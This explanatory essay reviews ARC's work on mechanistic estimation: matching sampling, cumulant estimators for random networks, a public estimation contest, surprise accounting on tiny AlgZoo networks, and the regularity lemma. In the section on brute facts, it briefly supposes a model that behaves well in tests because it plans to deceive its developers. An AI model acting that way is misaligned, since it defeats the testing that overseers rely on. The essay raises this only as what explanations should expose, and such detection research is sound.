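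If G has time for only 512 of the 1,024 cases, it will do only slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC aims to match sampling in general, though it expects to do far better on networks with a lot of structure. For example, a detector might flag an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while sampling until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10¹⁸.

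### Why the question has to be random

An earlier version of the principle had no context, and G only had to estimate a single average. This made the problem trivial, because π could contain the answer and G could copy it. In the current version, π must be fixed before anyone draws the context c. With a context of a few hundred bits, there are too many possible questions for π to list every answer, so π has to contain something that helps with all of them.

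The error bound applies to an average over contexts because no estimator could be expected to handle every context. A context might describe a complicated program for the network to run, and π could not explain that program because π is fixed before the context is chosen.

The bound doesn't ensure completeness, because an estimator can satisfy it and still miss a rare behaviour. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1, their average variance is 0.25, and the network does something entirely different in one context in a billion. Ignoring those contexts adds at most one billionth to the average squared error, so the bound allows this omission until G has a budget of about 250 million runs. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator would detect such behaviour much sooner, but the principle doesn't guarantee it. The distribution of contexts acts as a test class here, since choosing it also determines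 which regularities G can miss while still satisfying the bound.

### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC proposes a "train and explain" version to address the problem of finding π. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights θ, where s includes the random starting weights and the choice of training examples. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into π in time O(Time(T)). The other conditions stay the same, except that the error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts. If E took exactly as long as T, training and explaining a network would take twice as long as training it alone.

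E can follow every training step and update π as the weights change. It also has access to every random choice made in training, so the cryptographic obstacles to inspecting a finished network don't refute this version.

ARC conjectures that each training algorithm has an explainer, which is a weaker claim than that one explainer works for all of them. A universal detector would also need a general recipe for constructing E. ARC hopes that gradient descent can find π in much the same way as it finds θ.

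An older argument by ARC suggests why this might work. If the explanation π is no longer than the network θ, a blind search should find π at least as quickly as it would find θ. But some explanations are longer than the thing they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a rule that fits in perhaps 200 bits, but the reason for a correlation between cells might be a moving pattern of 250 cells. Such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance, in which case a search through random grids would also find it. ARC admitted that it had neither a strong argument for tractability in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

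In *Competing with sampling*, ARC also suggests looking for compressed versions of the weights. If a structure is strong enough to mislead an estimator, describing it should make the weights shorter to write down. Once the weights can't be compressed further, a method that works for random weights might be enough. ARC no longer thinks this works quite as stated. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that a network could begin by applying a one-way function to its weights, and then the function's output might need compressing instead.

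G has no way to check π in either version of the principle. If training tried many random networks and kept the one with the strangest average, E could report this but might have no short proof of it. ARC accepts this because the error bound would hold regardless. Checking π would require up to |θ| times as much computation, which ARC does not expect to be feasible in practice.

### Wide random networks

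The first published success concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with L hidden layers of n units each, where every weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The paper's estimator takes the weights of one such network and predicts the average of each output when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. It needs no π and never runs the network.

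The first layer is easy. A weighted sum of normal inputs is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. If a unit has weights 0.6 and 0.8, the variance is 1, and the average after the ReLU is about 0.399. Later layers are harder because their activations are only approximately normal. Wu and colleagues describe the activations by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far several activations jointly depart from a normal distribution, for which all of them are zero. The estimator tracks cumulants up to some order K:

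1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each layer of weights, it combines the cumulants by multiplying and adding.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, it approximates the ReLU by a sum of polynomials chosen to fit normally distributed values well. From their coefficients it calculates the new cumulants and drops whatever is too small to matter.
4. At the end, it returns the first-order cumulants of the outputs.

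The estimator can drop higher powers of the covariance between two different units, because that covariance is typically about 1/√n and its higher powers are negligible in a wide network. A unit's own variance doesn't shrink as the network widens, so the estimator has to be more accurate for terms in which the same unit appears repeatedly. With this refinement and a related correction, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When Wu and colleagues removed both, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

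They prove that for any fixed depth, their fastest version achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n/ε²), while sampling takes O(n²/ε²). The theorem requires ε² to be at most about 1/n², but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLUs, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over about 17 billion runs. At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with (L/n)ᴷ, in which case a deeper network would also have to be wider to keep the error from growing.

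The method's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. In four-layer networks whose last ReLUs had been replaced by a test for values above 3, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error under 30 per cent, using the same amount of computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero, because most batches contain no events and give an estimate of zero, while the rare batch that contains one gives an estimate about a hundred times too high.

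These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the estimators are often slower than sampling, which ARC attributes to unoptimised code.

A more serious limitation is that ignoring most high-order cumulants is safe when the weights are random but may not be safe after training. In the parity network, every cumulant that links two or three of the three relevant inputs and the output is zero, and only the one that links all four is nonzero. An estimator that stopped at K = 3 would treat the output as unrelated to the inputs. For trained networks, ARC wants π to specify which high-order cumulants to track and to update this list at every training step. ARC compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction and the update rule to the inductive step, which nobody has yet.

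The closest attempt in *Competing with sampling* concerned a network with one very wide hidden layer, random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. ARC found a way to put the necessary coefficients into π and believed that E could learn them during training. But it had not yet found a fast enough way to sum the resulting infinite series, except when the hidden layer was extremely wide.

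### A public contest

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the random-network problem to everyone in May 2026. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper and that ARC is very confident they can be improved. Contestants write a program that predicts the average activations of random ReLU networks from their weights, using any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd, the score is the mean squared error on the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, with a minimum multiplier of one half.

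AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. ARC had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The Phase 1 networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. For Phase 2, the organisers made them 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make methods based on cumulants more competitive. In both phases, the budget was enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, so it has no results yet.

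The Phase 1 outcome doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since better mechanistic methods may exist that nobody found in time. But it shows that the base case is still open for networks that are deep relative to their width. The Phase 2 networks should be considerably easier, because their ratio of depth to width is 1 to 64, compared with 1 to 8 in Phase 1. Wu and colleagues did well on four-layer networks with the same 1 to 64 ratio. A win for cumulants in Phase 2 would therefore be little evidence about deeper networks. ARC also awards a prize for algorithmic ideas, and says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

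### Brute facts and wasted effort

Random networks have learned nothing about the world, so they avoid the part of the problem that Matolcsi considers hardest. In 2025, after leaving ARC, he pointed out that some of a language model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training data. They did so because of American politics, and no analysis of the weights will recover those reasons. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and thinks an explanation has to take them as given.

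It is hard to decide which regularities need no further explanation. If "Obama follows Barack" needs none, someone could also treat "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as a brute fact about the training data. But a model might behave well in tests because it is planning to deceive its developers, which is the kind of reason ARC wants an explanation to reveal.

His other main objection is about capacity allocation, meaning how a search divides its limited capacity among the things it could explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its capacity rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, and never find the mechanism behind a deceptive answer. When Matolcsi was at ARC, it planned to design a measure of explanation quality that would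 set the right priorities. He saw no way to construct one, and put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about zero. He says his colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It used to think it might have to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, but it now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, if a chess program is 96.2 per cent less likely to win against a particular opponent after losing its queen, ARC wants to deduce that number from the rules and the two players' programs, more accurately than by playing a comparable number of games.

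He also thinks ARC no longer needs anything like capacity allocation for such systems. The search would learn a single π for the whole network instead of choosing which facts to explain, and π would have roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. Given π, the estimator should be able to answer typical questions about the network, although a very specific question might need extra advice. Christiano distinguishes a model's learned structure, all of which ARC wants to capture, from an exponential amount of unstructured detail in its behaviour. The detail doesn't go into π, but the estimator works out more of it as its computing budget grows, as with the 1,024 cases in the example above.

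This is a good answer for closed systems. The example of Newton is much weaker there, because π has room to store two facts separately, just as the network does, and unifying them helps only if it improves the estimates. But the answer depends heavily on what counts as "typical", since a deceptive mechanism that affects very few typical questions might still be missing from π.

For models trained on real data, Christiano would first learn a set of simple facts about the data and then deduce the model's behaviour from them. One such fact is "Obama follows Barack", which takes up only a tiny part of the model. If the model uses a calculator, another would be "the calculator gives accurate results". A method that favours simple facts should not start from "this model always behaves well", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

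Christiano concedes that there is still a question of capacity allocation here, namely which facts about the data to learn. He would like them to be roughly the ones the model has learned, and suggests finding them by training on a prediction loss, as was done for the model. This is plausible but untested. ARC has set the problem aside until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and another ARC researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem.

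### Christiano's odds

Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He is less confident that a search can find them, and puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it at "less than 50-50". His main reason for optimism is that mathematicians working by hand have discovered thousands of surprising phenomena and reliably explained them. He hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what gradient descent has found. The analogy is suggestive, but mathematicians could take as long as they needed, whereas ARC needs explaining a network to take about as much compute as training it, even as networks grow.

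He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that broadly surpass humans make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and to produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

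## How large a network has been completely explained?

ARC's standard requires an automatic method, but its researchers have got a little further by hand. They believe they fully understand one trained network with 10 parameters (individual weights) and more or less understand another with 32. They put substantial effort into understanding a third, with 432, and failed. All three come from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases published in January 2026 for anyone who aims to explain a network completely. The networks are tiny, but ARC's definition of full understanding is unusually exact.

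### Counting surprise

The definition relies on surprise accounting, ARC's way of scoring an explanation in bits. An event with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1/1,024 carries ten. An explanation's score is the sum of two amounts of surprise, and a lower score is better. The first is the surprise within the explanation itself, which grows each time the explanation relies on a check that could have come out differently. The second is the surprise that remains, meaning how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew the explanation.

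ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. It consists of two halves that feed into one last gate, and it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without any explanation, each of these outputs could as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs one bit, because it could have been an AND. Since an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, each TRUE then carries only about 0.4 bits. Further patterns in the two halves reduce the total again:

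| Explanation | Bits spent | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Once the last pattern is included, one half of the circuit is exactly the negation of the other, and "A or not A" is always true. The pattern of NOT gates saved almost nothing when ARC first noticed it, but the final explanation depends on it. A search that kept only steps with a large immediate benefit could have stopped at 107 bits.

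ARC calls an understanding of a network full, and stops there, when the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates, for instance, applies about ten bits. In the example, ARC drew one half of the circuit at random and then built the other half as its negation. That fixed 22 yes-or-no choices, and the last gate adds one more. The resulting 23 bits exactly equal the total surprise of the best explanation, so there is no reason to expect a better one unless some further pattern arose by accident.

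Most interpretability research has no such stopping rule. A circuit can match the network on every test prompt and still omit something. Searching for the shortest description has the same problem, because someone might always find a shorter one later. Surprise accounting avoids this by comparing an explanation with the process that produced the network, so nobody has to rule out every other explanation.

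The rule is open to dispute, though. Nobody knows how to measure the bits of optimisation that gradient descent applies. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit, but usually a very loose one. The number of bits a check takes also depends on which alternatives one considers. Identifying the OR gate takes one bit if the only alternative is AND, but three if there are eight kinds of gate. The tally also includes the bits for the result of each comparison but not for the choice of what to compare, so someone who tried a thousand patterns before finding one that worked would report the same total as someone who tried it first.

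Neither a low total nor a short description guarantees insight. If a network has memorised a list of facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as its explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total. Readers who want to learn something from an explanation will find this standard too lenient.

### Ten parameters

AlgZoo contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent by far the most time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network reads the list one number at a time and stores what it needs in d hidden neurons. If h is the list of their current values and x is the next number, each step computes

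new h = ReLU(W_hh × h + W_hi × x),

where W_hh and W_hi are tables of weights and h starts at zero. After the last number, a third table converts h into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. For a list of n numbers there are d + d² + dn parameters. Two neurons and two numbers therefore give 10 parameters, four neurons and three numbers give 32, and 16 neurons and ten numbers give 432. ARC tests the networks on lists of independent standard normal numbers.

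In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC hand-built a network that always finds it. After reading x₀, one neuron holds max(0, x₀) and the other holds max(0, −x₀), so subtracting the second from the first recovers x₀. In the next step, the neurons become max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁). Only one can be positive, and it shows which number is smaller.

The trained network is almost as good, with an error on about 1 in 13,000 lists. ARC explained this figure in five steps:

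1. Rescale each neuron so that its input weight is +1 or −1. This doesn't change what the network computes, so it costs no surprise.
2. Check the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size. This costs 14 bits.
3. Deduce that the difference between the two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values change only at a few rays from the origin, which divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. This follows from the previous step and costs nothing.
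4. In the four wedges that lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, check which coefficient is larger. This costs 4 bits, and the results guarantee a correct answer everywhere in those wedges.
5. In the two wedges that contain the line, check that the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. This costs 11 bits per wedge, or 22 in total.

If the coefficients in the last two wedges were exactly equal, the network would never make a mistake. Because they differ slightly, its decision boundary tilts away from the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is wrong in the thin slivers between the boundary and that line. These slivers take up about 1 part in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

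The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the calculation is nearly exact. A random network would pass every check by luck about once in a trillion attempts. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges almost equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and if each weight has 32 bits, the upper limit on the optimisation applied is 320 bits, eight times the total.

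The tally seems slightly too high. In each of the four outer wedges, only one neuron is active at the end, so the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of a single weight in W_hh. Step 2 already compares that weight with 1, so step 4 counts the same four facts again, and 36 bits would be enough. This doesn't change the conclusion, but it shows that surprise accounting still depends on careful counting by hand.

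The analysis is hard to fault as an explanation. The six wedges cover every possible input, so any other fact about the network's behaviour also follows from the weights and the wedges.

### Thirty-two parameters

Checking the wedges one by one works only because there are six. In general, the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, and each number that a recurrent network processes acts like another layer. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and takes ten steps, so it has 160 places where a ReLU can be on or off, which makes about 10⁴⁸ combinations. Most of these can't occur, but even a tiny fraction would be too many to check.

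Such a list would also fail as an explanation. At 32 bits each, 432 weights contain 13,824 bits. If checking each region added one bit of surprise, the total would exceed this after about 14,000 regions. The weights limit how much optimisation there can have been, so an explanation whose total surprise exceeds the bits in the weights can't count as full understanding. The method would also become much slower than sampling, whose accuracy for a given number of runs doesn't depend on the number of regions.

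ARC considers even the 32-parameter network too deep for a purely brute-force explanation. Its researchers instead used approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several. The hand-built network for two numbers has an exact symmetry. Changing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of the two neurons and therefore the two scores, so checking half the input plane also determines the results for the other half. Trained networks have such symmetries only approximately. Treating them as exact reduces computation and surprise but makes the estimate less accurate.

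The 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC's researchers produced two mechanistic estimates of this accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. They report that they can roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand the network, and say only that they think they more or less do. They also used their analysis to build a network by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate. This is good evidence that they understand how a network of this kind can do the task, although it doesn't show that they have accounted for all of the trained network's errors.

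### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The network for ten numbers is right 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. It has far too many regions for the previous approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. After rescaling, a few neurons had weights close to −1, 0 or +1 and almost no connections from the rest of the network, which made them interpretable.

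Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number raised it. (The maximum counts as zero if every number has been negative.) If the list begins 3, 5, then after the 5, neuron 2 is about 3 and neuron 4 is about 2, which add up to the maximum of 5.

Neurons 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number, and neuron 6 holds the same gap but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum. If the first three numbers are 3, 5 and 1, neuron 7 is about 5 − 1 = 4, and neuron 6 is about 3 − 1 = 2 because it leaves out the 5. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons to leave out the third-latest number instead.

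These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because removing a number from a list lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The new maximum is then the second-largest number, which the network has to locate. ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums, with an accuracy of 99 per cent.

The hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't contain a copy of it. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built version. Most of the 11 neurons ARC didn't decode are densely connected, which makes their weights much harder to interpret. Even the descriptions of the decoded neurons are approximate, and the errors grow as neurons build on one another.

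Those errors matter because the aim is to deduce the network's accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Since five neurons compute useful maximums, we would expect the network to do much better than 10 per cent, but we can't tell from this whether its accuracy should be 90, 95 or 99 per cent. The network's mistakes depend on small differences between scores, and these depend on the neurons nobody has decoded and on the deviations that the approximate descriptions ignore. ARC therefore regards its account as incomplete and has no adequate estimate of the accuracy. It expects that a solution would have to combine the analysis of individual neurons with the symmetry-based calculations it used for the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis.

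### An open challenge

ARC has invited other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match here because it needs so little computation. One run of the network takes just under 3,000 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about three million and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points.

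A method could estimate one network's accuracy correctly by chance, so ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Testing the method on networks trained from different random seeds would be better but take more compute, and AlgZoo includes five more networks with the same architecture for this purpose. Meeting the challenge would not amount to full understanding, which ARC considers harder, but ARC would still call success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo, a major research breakthrough.

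At least two readers worked on the problem in the discussion below ARC's post. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their activations are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, whose weights depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This formula explains 99.2 per cent of the variance overall, but only about 95 per cent on some subsets. The reader had only partly worked out how the network's weights produce this pattern, hadn't examined most of the other neurons, and didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position. The reader said the explanation was far from complete by ARC's standard.

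Martin Keane found that removing almost any neuron hurt the accuracy badly, so the network seems to use all of them, and there is no small circuit to study alone. When Keane set all inputs except the two largest to zero, the network was always right. In these simplified runs, the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest.

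A commenter asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane responded with a method that first works out which ReLUs are active at each step. Given that pattern, every step is linear, so the steps can be multiplied into a single matrix. There are 90 such matrices, one for each ordered pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy, which is far fewer than the number of regions. Each matrix is also fairly simple. If the largest number comes before the second largest, three directions account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the scores. If it comes after, one direction accounts for 87 to 93 per cent.

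But Keane was unsure whether this followed the brief exactly, and didn't estimate the accuracy or compare an estimate with sampling, so neither attempt met ARC's criterion. The approach also leaves out the effects of the other eight numbers. The network makes no mistakes when those numbers are zero, so a description of those runs predicts an accuracy of 100 per cent. The actual accuracy is 4.7 percentage points lower because of the omitted effects.

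ARC's later work on random networks doesn't solve the problem either, because the 432-parameter network is trained. Even for random weights, Wu and colleagues don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when a network is narrow or very deep, and this one has only 16 neurons per step and takes ten steps.

### From hundreds of parameters to billions

ARC argues that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very large models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Others have tried to fully understand small networks, including ones that check whether brackets balance or do modular addition. ARC doesn't think this work brings the field close to understanding the AlgZoo networks by the standard of surprise accounting. It expects that fully explaining a network with a few hundred parameters will have to become easy before anyone can do the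 same for a model with billions.

This argument is convincing when the goal is complete explanation. Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a complete explanation of such a model would have to include how it does this. A method that can't explain 432 parameters devoted to this task is unlikely to explain the same ability inside a model that also does thousands of other things.

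The figure of 32 parameters reflects how far a few people got with largely manual methods, not what is possible in principle. ARC describes those methods as a warm-up for the automatic approach it wants. Difficulty doesn't depend on size alone. ARC's 22-neuron network is more accurate and easier to understand than the 16-neuron one that training produced. Small networks may be hard to read partly because the task has to fit into so few neurons. If so, a larger network trained on the same task might be easier to explain. ARC's results don't test this, because a person designed the 22-neuron network to be readable.

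A partial explanation of a large model can still be useful, for example to someone who wants to know whether the model represents a particular concept and doesn't need to predict its accuracy to within a percentage point. But a partial explanation can't support the claim that nothing important is missing. ARC described five neurons in the 432-parameter network almost exactly and built a working solution from the same idea, but still could not account for how often the network is right.

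## What can be guaranteed for a chosen class of regularities?

ARC's stopping rule depends on how much optimisation produced a network, and nobody knows how to measure that. A more modest guarantee doesn't need this measurement. An analyst chooses a class of tests in advance and asks for a simple model that gives nearly the same result as the network on every test in the class. Complexity theorists have proved that such a model always exists, whatever the network computes, and that the number of tests needed to build it doesn't depend on the network's size.

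### The regularity lemma

This result is the regularity lemma, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved for arbitrary functions on a finite set of inputs. Let g be a network with one output between −1 and 1, and fix a probability for each input x. A test f is a function of the input, also with values between −1 and 1, and its result is the average of f(x)g(x), or E[fg] for short. For every class F of tests and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a model h with values between −1 and 1 such that:

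- |E[fg] − E[fh]| ≤ ε for every test f in F;
- h is a weighted sum of at most 1/ε² tests from F, with any total above 1 or below −1 cut off at that limit.

For ε = 0.05, 400 tests are enough, whether F has a thousand members or a trillion. The proof is a procedure for building h:

1. Start with h = 0.
2. Look for a test f in F, or the negative of one, for which E[f(g − h)] is greater than ε. If there is none, stop.
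3. Otherwise, add εf to h and go back to step 2.

If the procedure stops, h passes every test. To prove that it does stop, we can follow the average squared error, E[(g − h)²]. This is at most 1 at the start, because h is 0 and g is never larger than 1 in size, and it can't fall below 0. Each correction lowers it by

2ε × E[f(g − h)] − ε² × E[f²] > 2ε² − ε² = ε².

The first term is greater than 2ε² because the test failed, and the second is at most ε² because |f| never exceeds 1, so each reduction is greater than ε². At most 1/ε² such reductions are possible, which is 400 for ε = 0.05.

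This version doesn't cap the sum, so after 400 corrections of 0.05 it could reach 20, although g never exceeds 1. Trevisan and colleagues cut off the sum at −1 and 1 and add a term to the squared error to account for the excess. The limit of 1/ε² corrections stays the same.

The corrections can also be larger. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) states a version in which a test that fails by β leads to a correction of size β, which reduces the squared error by at least β². A test that matches the network perfectly then needs one correction instead of 19.

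### What the list of corrections contains

The detector lists the failed tests as regularities. Each one identified a pattern that the model had missed up to that point, and after the last correction no test in the class shows a discrepancy greater than ε. The detector is complete in the sense that h accounts for the result of every test in the class. The list may still omit some tests that correlate with the network, because when two tests are almost identical, correcting for one also corrects for the other.

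Tests can use white-box access, because a neuron's activation is also a function of the input. An analyst could include the activation of neuron 40 in the class, or let g be a neuron's activation instead of the network's output. But a correlation doesn't show that the network uses a pattern, so the lemma doesn't distinguish learned regularities from those that are merely present.

The most serious gap is that the guarantee doesn't cover regularities outside the chosen class. On the three-input parity network, a class limited to single inputs and pairs leaves h at 0, so the guarantee holds even though h has captured nothing the network learned.

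Even within the class, h can disagree with g on many inputs. The lemma also covers random functions, which no simple model could predict. It only ensures that no test in the class does much to separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low. Trevisan and colleagues show that if g only takes the values −1 and 1, the average error of h is at most twice that of the best test in F, plus ε.

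The tolerance can also hide rare behaviour. An error in h can be as large as 2, so an error on a share p of inputs changes a test's result by at most 2p. With ε = 0.05, the model may be completely wrong on up to 2.5 per cent of inputs, even if a test in the class picks out exactly those inputs. Lowering that share to one in a million would require ε = 0.000002, which would raise the limit on corrections to 250 billion.

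A richer class leaves fewer gaps but can make the model harder to understand. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) note in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that finding a simple h is trivial if g is itself in the class, because h can then be g. For interpretability, that would mean explaining the network with a copy of itself. Trevisan and colleagues also prove that h can't in general be much simpler than the tests. For any given size, they construct a function that no Boolean circuit of that size can imitate closely enough to pass every test of a somewhat larger size.

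*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gets around this limit. It proves that, for any constant tolerance, every function with yes-or-no answers, including randomised functions, has a model that passes even tests polynomially larger than the model. The size of the tests depends on the function but stays below a single bound that holds for all functions. This guarantee is stronger, but the model may still be a large Boolean circuit that nobody can read.

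### From averages to individual predictions

The lemma's condition concerns averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose g(x) is the probability that a language model refuses prompt x, and h predicts 0.3 for half of all French prompts and 0.7 for the other half. If the true rates are 0.4 and 0.6, both predictions are off by 0.1, but the average for French prompts is correct at 0.5. A test that only picks out French prompts therefore does not detect these errors.

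*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a stricter condition than calibration, to keep risk scores from being wrong for particular groups of people. Scores are calibrated if the outcome occurs about as often as the scores indicate, so that about 30 per cent of cases scored 0.3 have it. They are multicalibrated if this also holds, for every score, within every group in a chosen class. The groups can overlap, and there can be far too many to recalibrate one by one.

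Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the lemma's condition is what fairness researchers call multiaccuracy, which requires the average to be right in every group. Multicalibration, a stronger requirement, strengthens the lemma with little added complexity. It divides the inputs into a number of parts proportional to 1/ε. In each part, except some that contain very few inputs, no test in the class can distinguish the network from a constant by more than ε. For the refusal model, once we know which part a prompt belongs to, no test in the class would help much more in predicting whether the model will refuse.

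Multicalibration doesn't make h readable either. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* shows that a network whose squared error is close to the lowest achievable at its size is usually close to multicalibrated for tests that smaller networks can compute. So a good h could be a second network trained to imitate the first, and it might be no easier to explain than the first.

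### How many runs the tests need

For most networks, an analyst cannot average a test over all inputs and has to estimate the result from a sample. If the quantity being averaged lies between −1 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of n independent samples differs from the true average by more than t with probability at most 2 × e^(−nt²/2).

Suppose the class contains a million tests, and we want all the results to be within 0.05 of the truth with 99 per cent confidence. The tests' error probabilities add up to at most 2,000,000 × e^(−0.00125n). This bound falls to 0.01 when n is 800 × ln(200,000,000), or about 15,300. Every test can use the same runs of the network, so about 15,300 runs are enough for all million tests.

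The number of tests has little effect on the number of runs needed. Making the class ten times larger adds only about 1,840 runs, whereas halving the tolerance quadruples the number. Estimating the gap E[f(g − h)] directly also takes about four times as many runs, because g − h can be as large as 2 in absolute value. Sampling error adds to the tolerance, so if a test passes with a measured gap of 0.05, the true gap could be 0.1.

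This calculation assumes that the analyst chose the tests before seeing the samples. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain why this assumption fails for multicalibration. The procedure checks groups such as "French prompts with a score of 0.3", and which prompts belong to that group depends on earlier corrections, which depended on the samples. The researchers reuse the data safely by adding techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much a result can depend on any one data point. Someone explaining a network can solve the problem more easily by running the network on new inputs after each correction.

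Multicalibration also needs more samples than ordinary calibration. A model that always predicts the overall average is calibrated, and estimating that average to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. For ε = 0.05, that is about 20 times as many samples as ordinary calibration needs.

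### Searching for a failing test

Step 2 of the procedure takes the most computation. Someone must find a failing test or establish that there is none, and the lemma doesn't provide a fast way to do this. A computer can easily check a million tests, but there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ parities of 10 inputs out of 100. About 28,600 runs would be enough to estimate all their correlations with a network to within 0.05, but comparing every parity with every run takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. At a billion operations per second, that would take about 16 years, and the search might have to be repeated after each correction.

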